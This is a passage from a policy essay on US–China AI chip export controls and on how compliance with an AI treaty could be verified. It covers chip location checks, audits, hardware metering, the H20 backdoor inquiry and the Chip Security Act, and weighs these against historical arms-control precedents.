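These lessons suggest that a lead built on export controls will shrink as the controls leak and allies tire of them. Beijing would then have reason to wait rather than accept McGuire's terms, and Washington would have reason to trade the controls while they still give it leverage.

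The comparison with AI fails at an important point. CoCom restricted Soviet imports, while the arms treaties limited missiles that the Soviet Union built itself, so a Soviet negotiator could accept a ceiling on missiles without asking the West for parts. A ceiling on compute would limit the same computing power that the chip controls withhold, so negotiators could hardly keep the two issues apart. CoCom also began before the Soviet and Western economies had many ties, whereas the chip rules cut off customers who had been buying for years.

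One kind of Cold War cooperation avoids that difficulty. In the podcast, McGuire says the United States quietly worked with Moscow on permissive action links, the coded locks that stop a thief or a rogue officer from setting off a nuclear weapon. These locks made the other side's arsenal safer without making it more powerful. Some methods for protecting AI models from theft or misuse may do the same for AI, and rivals could share them under any level of export control.

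### The nuclear bargain

Controls on nuclear exports resemble the chip rules more closely than CoCom does, because both restrict the key ingredients of a dangerous technology. Unlike the chip rules, though, nuclear controls rest on a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed in the 1970s after India tested a nuclear device, coordinates sales on those terms, so a country that wants a reactor knows what it has to do to get one.

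*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for chips. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would certify countries that regulate their most powerful AI properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. The suppliers would start with a registry that gave each chip a unique number, then add random audits and eventually build security features into the chips. Whether such checks would work is an engineering question, but Beijing would at least know how to qualify.

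Suppliers could enforce the agreement more easily than they can enforce nuclear export controls. Belfield reports that each good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith gave Mallaby a reason to doubt the nuclear analogy. A treaty can ban nuclear weapons and permit civilian reactors because the two are easy to tell apart. The same AI model can write a bank's software or break into it, so it is much harder to specify what a country has to renounce. Belfield's proposal avoids part of the problem by regulating the largest training runs, whatever their purpose, but it would stop working if developers learned to build dangerous models with little compute.

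China's place in the bargain is a harder problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty places its heaviest obligations on countries without nuclear weapons, and China joined it as a recognised nuclear power. The United States uses its chip rules to keep the technology from China, but in the AI dialogue it treats China as one of two powers responsible for managing that technology. Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections as a condition of buying American chips unless American data centres are inspected too.

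## Chip controls and the verification of AI agreements

Inspectors verifying an AI agreement would probably start with chips, which are easier to count and trace than models or data. As of 2023, according to Ansari, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips on processes finer than 14 nanometres, so a registry could track each chip from the factory.

The features that let Washington withhold chips from China would also let the two governments use chips to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Engineers are developing ways to locate exported chips and identify their users, mostly to enforce the American controls. The same methods could help verify an agreement, but only if Beijing trusted them.

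### A pact to declare large training runs

Daley uses a hypothetical agreement to work out what inspectors would need. The United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute. Developers, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if the two did not match. Neither country would have to stop training, and each would get warning of what the other was doing. This might appeal to both if neither expected a small lead to last.

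Suppose the threshold were 10^26 operations, the figure in the abandoned diffusion rule. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give a formula for auditing cloud companies that also shows what a run of this size takes:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000 on BIS's measure, below the H200 rule's ceiling of 21,000. If a developer sustains 40% of that speed for 90 days, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and the run needs about 32,000 chips.

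The secretariat would have to know how many chips each country has, where they are, who uses them and for what. It would also have to add up related jobs to detect a large training run split into smaller ones. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an older language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, could have disguised its training as 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each.

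### Where a chip is

Location verification relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, and the server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, and this one has to make the journey twice:

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

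If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 km away. A chip in Hainan, China, about 2,000 km from Singapore, would need at least 13 milliseconds. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so a chip that responds within 4 milliseconds over an ordinary cable is probably within 400 km.

A fast reply shows that a chip is near the server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is slow. An owner who wants to prove that a chip is not in China therefore needs a fast reply from a server somewhere else. The best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to a CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, that distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay. That accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not to tell two neighbouring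 data centres apart.

The limit set by the speed of light is impossible to beat but often loose. To get a tighter estimate, the servers' operators have to make assumptions about the speed of ordinary networks. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a chip's owner could use private high-speed cables to make the chip seem closer than it is. An adversary could also take over one of the servers. The method does not work on chips in a crate, so it cannot detect smuggling until someone plugs them in.

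Cost is not the obstacle, since even the highest estimate is tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue. Both studies take their cost figures from an earlier analysis by Brass and Aarne but report them differently. Ansari gives less than $1 million for setup and maintenance over several years. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

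Inspectors can also ask to see the chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy. If an owner had diverted 10% of its chips, a request for 30 would include at least one diverted chip 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If it had diverted only 1%, BIS would need to request about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one.

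Visits to data centres are more thorough, but an owner can deceive the inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers to replace machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on as well as read their labels.

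### Who uses a chip, and for what

End-user checks establish who is really buying or renting chips. Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to look into the owners, directors and subsidiaries of risky customers and compare them with the government's restricted lists. These checks work best before a sale, because they don't show what the buyer does later. In November 2026, Nvidia was reportedly asking neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, for lists of their customers before allocating chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

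End-use checks are meant to determine what the chips are used for. An auditor can compare a customer's stated business with the amount of compute it buys, but a front company with a plausible business would pass. Logs and bills from a cloud company are better evidence. After Avellar and Grunewald proposed their audits, BIS limited how much compute overseas data centres could rent to Chinese companies without a licence, which gives the audits an immediate use.

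Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but only where the data centre's owner cooperated. Researchers have not systematically tested whether the software would still work if developers disguised their training runs.

End-use checks would have less to establish under the declaration pact than under the export controls. A government that wants only to keep chips from the Chinese military has to know whether a model is for a hospital or a missile laboratory. The secretariat would only have to know that someone was training a large model, whatever its purpose.

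### Chips that report on their own use

Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults. Ansari considers them weak evidence when the chip's owner wants to cheat, because the software that runs the chip can access them.

A stronger design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put the AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor. This processor would monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip and produce signed records of its use. If anyone broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and might disable itself permanently. Another design would spread thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

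Developers might also prove how they trained a model. They would save copies of the weights at intervals, with a record of the data they used in between. An inspector would pick one interval, repeat that part of the training and check that it led from one copy to the next. The two sides could do this on a cluster they both trusted, to protect the developer's secrets. Nobody has yet shown that this scheme is secure against a determined cheat.

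### How much of this is ready

Avellar and Grunewald rated ten methods that BIS, exporters or auditors could put into practice within about a year, judging how reliably each would catch a violation. Ansari judged how close 20 hardware-related mechanisms were to being usable. The table matches similar methods from the two sets.

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Readiness (Ansari) |
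|---|---|---|
| Inspections on site | High, but intrusive | Usable now |
| Location by signal delay | High | Near-term |
| Random return of chips | High | Not rated |
| Video inspections | Medium | Not rated |
| Checks on customers | Medium | Near-term |
| Audits of cloud records | Medium | Records available now |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Low | Not rated |
| Metering built into chips | Not rated | Needs research |
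| Proof of how a model was trained | Not rated | Needs research |
| Large runs that start only with every party's approval | Not rated | Speculative |

Both sets of ratings are the researchers' judgements rather than test results. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining methods, so that a suspicious signal delay leads to a video inspection and then, if necessary, a visit.

Ansari's main finding is that, apart from physical inspection, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. Metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. Even if companies had started in April 2026, when Ansari published the study, it would not be widely installed until between late 2031 and 2034.

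The gap matters less for a pact meant only to give warning. Without new chips, inspections, cloud records and location checks could still expose many large undeclared runs. A strict limit on how much compute each country could use would need much more precise measurement.

### The H20 inquiry and the Chip Security Act

Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that a later agreement could use. But Beijing has already encountered these methods as part of an embargo. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in the chip.

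In the statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking. The regulator also cited American AI experts who had allegedly revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The quoted passages do not mention any test of the H20 itself.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports that the company added in August that chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would exploit them. Chinese law does not normally treat a summons, such as the one Nvidia received, as a penalty,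 according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

The inquiry is weak evidence of what Beijing believed, because raising doubts about the H20 also helped Huawei sell chips. Still, the worry was reasonable. A location check alone cannot switch a chip off, but an engineer could extend it to do so. Ansari describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working if it cannot prove that it is in a permitted place.

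Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require location verification for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed for facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips.

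The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Foster had no written confirmation and had an interest in making the claim, but Nvidia soon acted as if he was right. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips for BIS audits.

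Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has set no date for the requirement. The tool relies on signed reports that work only with Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so they would not help find a smuggled H200.

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, removed the bill's last obstacle in the Senate by endorsing it on 3 December, hours before Jensen Huang testified to the committee about smuggling. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was expected to pass within days.

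Supporters of chip tracking have presented it as part of the embargo. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wants a tag on every exported chip to show which country it ends up in. The same defence bill would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict the servicing of chipmaking tools there. As these reports describe it, nothing in the package would let China check chips in American data centres.

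A Chinese official would learn little about American aims from the tracking requirement alone, since Washington would want to catch smugglers on either the narrow or the broad reading. But tracking could make narrower controls possible. If Kot is right that the ban covers the whole country because BIS could not tell good buyers from bad, reliable checks on location and users would remove one reason for it. Washington could offer to license more chips to Chinese companies that accepted the checks. Beijing might then see the checks as a way to get the controls relaxed, although it would have to trust that they could not be used to disable the chips.

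### Counting hidden chips

To notice an undeclared run, the secretariat would first need a reliable count of the chips each country had at the start. Suppose China had a million chips of the kind in the earlier example. A 90-day run would need 32,000, or only 3.2%, and a 180-day run would need half as many. An inventory that was off by 5% could therefore miss a run. If the United States had ten million, a 90-day run would need only 0.3% of its chips, so China would have reason to demand an even more accurate count from the United States.

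The export controls make it harder to count the chips in China because smugglers leave false records. Owners of smuggled chips also have reason to hide them, which is Pauly's problem of self-incrimination. Washington could reduce that problem by promising not to use the declarations for enforcement, in effect granting an amnesty for chips already in China. Members of Congress who want to track smuggled chips would probably dislike that.

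Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad, so inspectors might have to count chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need cooperation from other countries that host chips.

Inspectors could look for hidden clusters from outside by using infrared cameras to detect the heat data centres give off. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring would misidentify other computing as AI training. Developers also may not need one large site, since start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on several continents, linked by the ordinary internet. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but the method is improving.

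China's own chips are the largest gap. Huawei chips have no Nvidia key to answer a location check, and Congress cannot order Huawei to add one. When the controls push a Chinese company from Nvidia to Huawei, they put its computing power beyond the reach of American tracking. Ansari estimates that chipmaking may become less concentrated in a few friendly countries between 2032 and 2036, about when metering hardware would become widespread.

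Satellite images and electricity records can help show whether a Chinese chip factory is operating. Inspectors inside the factory could count its output, but only with Beijing's permission.

### What both sides could trust

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how rivals could trust the same device. One option is to publish the design so that experts from any country can examine it, but this may not be enough, because a designer can hide a weakness even in a published design. They note a long-standing suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. A suspicious government might therefore insist on a new design that engineers from both countries develop together, justifying each choice to one another.

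Rivals that could not work together might put two security processors in each device, one from each side. The device would lock if their results differed, so neither country could exploit a backdoor in its own processor without the other processor exposing it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which they think buyers could bear. Each side could also make the sealed enclosures that protect the other side's chips, and would then have good reason to make them strong.

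Both sides would also have to watch the factories, because someone could alter even well-designed chips during production. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one in every thousand finished devices for detailed testing. If 1,000 devices had been altered, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.999^1,000).

Tampering with the hardware should leave evidence that an inspector can find later, but the hardware would not have to be unbreakable. According to Ansari, a well-equipped state laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. Ansari is more worried about a state altering the design or the production line, because one change there would affect every chip.

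A shared device should probably measure and report without being able to shut anything down. Ansari considers the objection to remote disabling political rather than technical, because countries that import chips will not give a foreign government that power. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor. An off-switch would help enforce an embargo, so equipment that suits American export enforcement may be wrong for a treaty.

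Reciprocity would also change what the equipment signals. Checks that apply only to exported chips show that Washington distrusts foreigners. If a joint body applied the same checks to American data centres, that would be a costly signal of the kind CSET described, and American companies would probably resist it.

### When better checking makes agreement harder

Daley argues that solving one verification problem for AI can make another worse. The historical example is the 1963 negotiation of a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. The treaty that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such inspections.

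In AI agreements, doubts about compliance and fears of spying could reinforce each other. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how a laboratory works, where its equipment fails and which sites do secret work. To protect those secrets, the inspected country hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Better AI tools can extract more from the remaining data, but they can also uncover more secrets. Domestic opponents of the agreement then cite the remaining doubt to demand more access, and the fear of spying grows.

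The chip controls strengthen this cycle. A list of China's clusters, their chips and their shortages would help inspectors, but BIS could also use it to decide which suppliers to pursue and which product to restrict next. Beijing would therefore lose more by opening its data centres than it would without the controls. A promise to withhold the inspectors' findings from BIS would help only if Beijing could check that Washington was keeping it.

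Daley's main remedy is monitoring that reveals whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, with a record that the inspected country can audit. Researchers have measured and reduced the leakage of other information in six limited tasks, but not against a hostile state. Daley also wants engineers from both countries to start testing methods together before governments fix their positions. Scientists did this for nuclear testing, and their work later went into the system for verifying the comprehensive test ban treaty, but it took them two decades, which is too long for AI.

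This is a warning about how negotiations might go rather than a finding, because no government has yet tried to verify an AI agreement. The history also gives some reason for hope, since Washington and Moscow eventually let each other's inspectors into nuclear weapons sites. A pact that requires only notice might also survive more doubt about compliance than one that limits training. If one side failed to make a declaration, the other would lose some notice but would not have given up any training of its own.

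### Whether AI can be counted at all

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. A single model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, and an inspector would see no change in the hardware. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would rather deny China chips, tools and cloud access for as long as possible. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the argument about counting.)

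The argument is strong against agreements on how countries use AI, such as the public commitments that American and Chinese leaders have made on human control of nuclear weapons and human involvement in military decisions. Counting chips would verify neither commitment. The argument is weaker against the declaration pact, which concerns the size of a training run and would apply equally to a legal assistant and a hacking tool.

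Dodge and Hochberg also rely on the kind of counting they consider impossible. They write that computing time does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on chips and cloud services. The November rule on overseas data centres enforces such controls with a ceiling on compute. Their evidence of smuggling and rented chips is a problem for an embargo as well as a treaty. They could fairly reply that an embargo is useful even if it leaks, whereas a few thousand hidden chips might ruin an agreement.

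China's record of keeping agreements is a reason to demand good verification, but it justifies refusing an agreement only if good verification is unattainable. Verification would not have to depend on Chinese courts if inspectors could visit sites and test chips themselves.

A harder problem for any compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less training compute, such as distillation or letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers. Daley accepts that training compute is only a temporary warning sign of what a model can do. Negotiators would have to revise the threshold regularly, and each revision would reopen the argument about how much inspection is enough.
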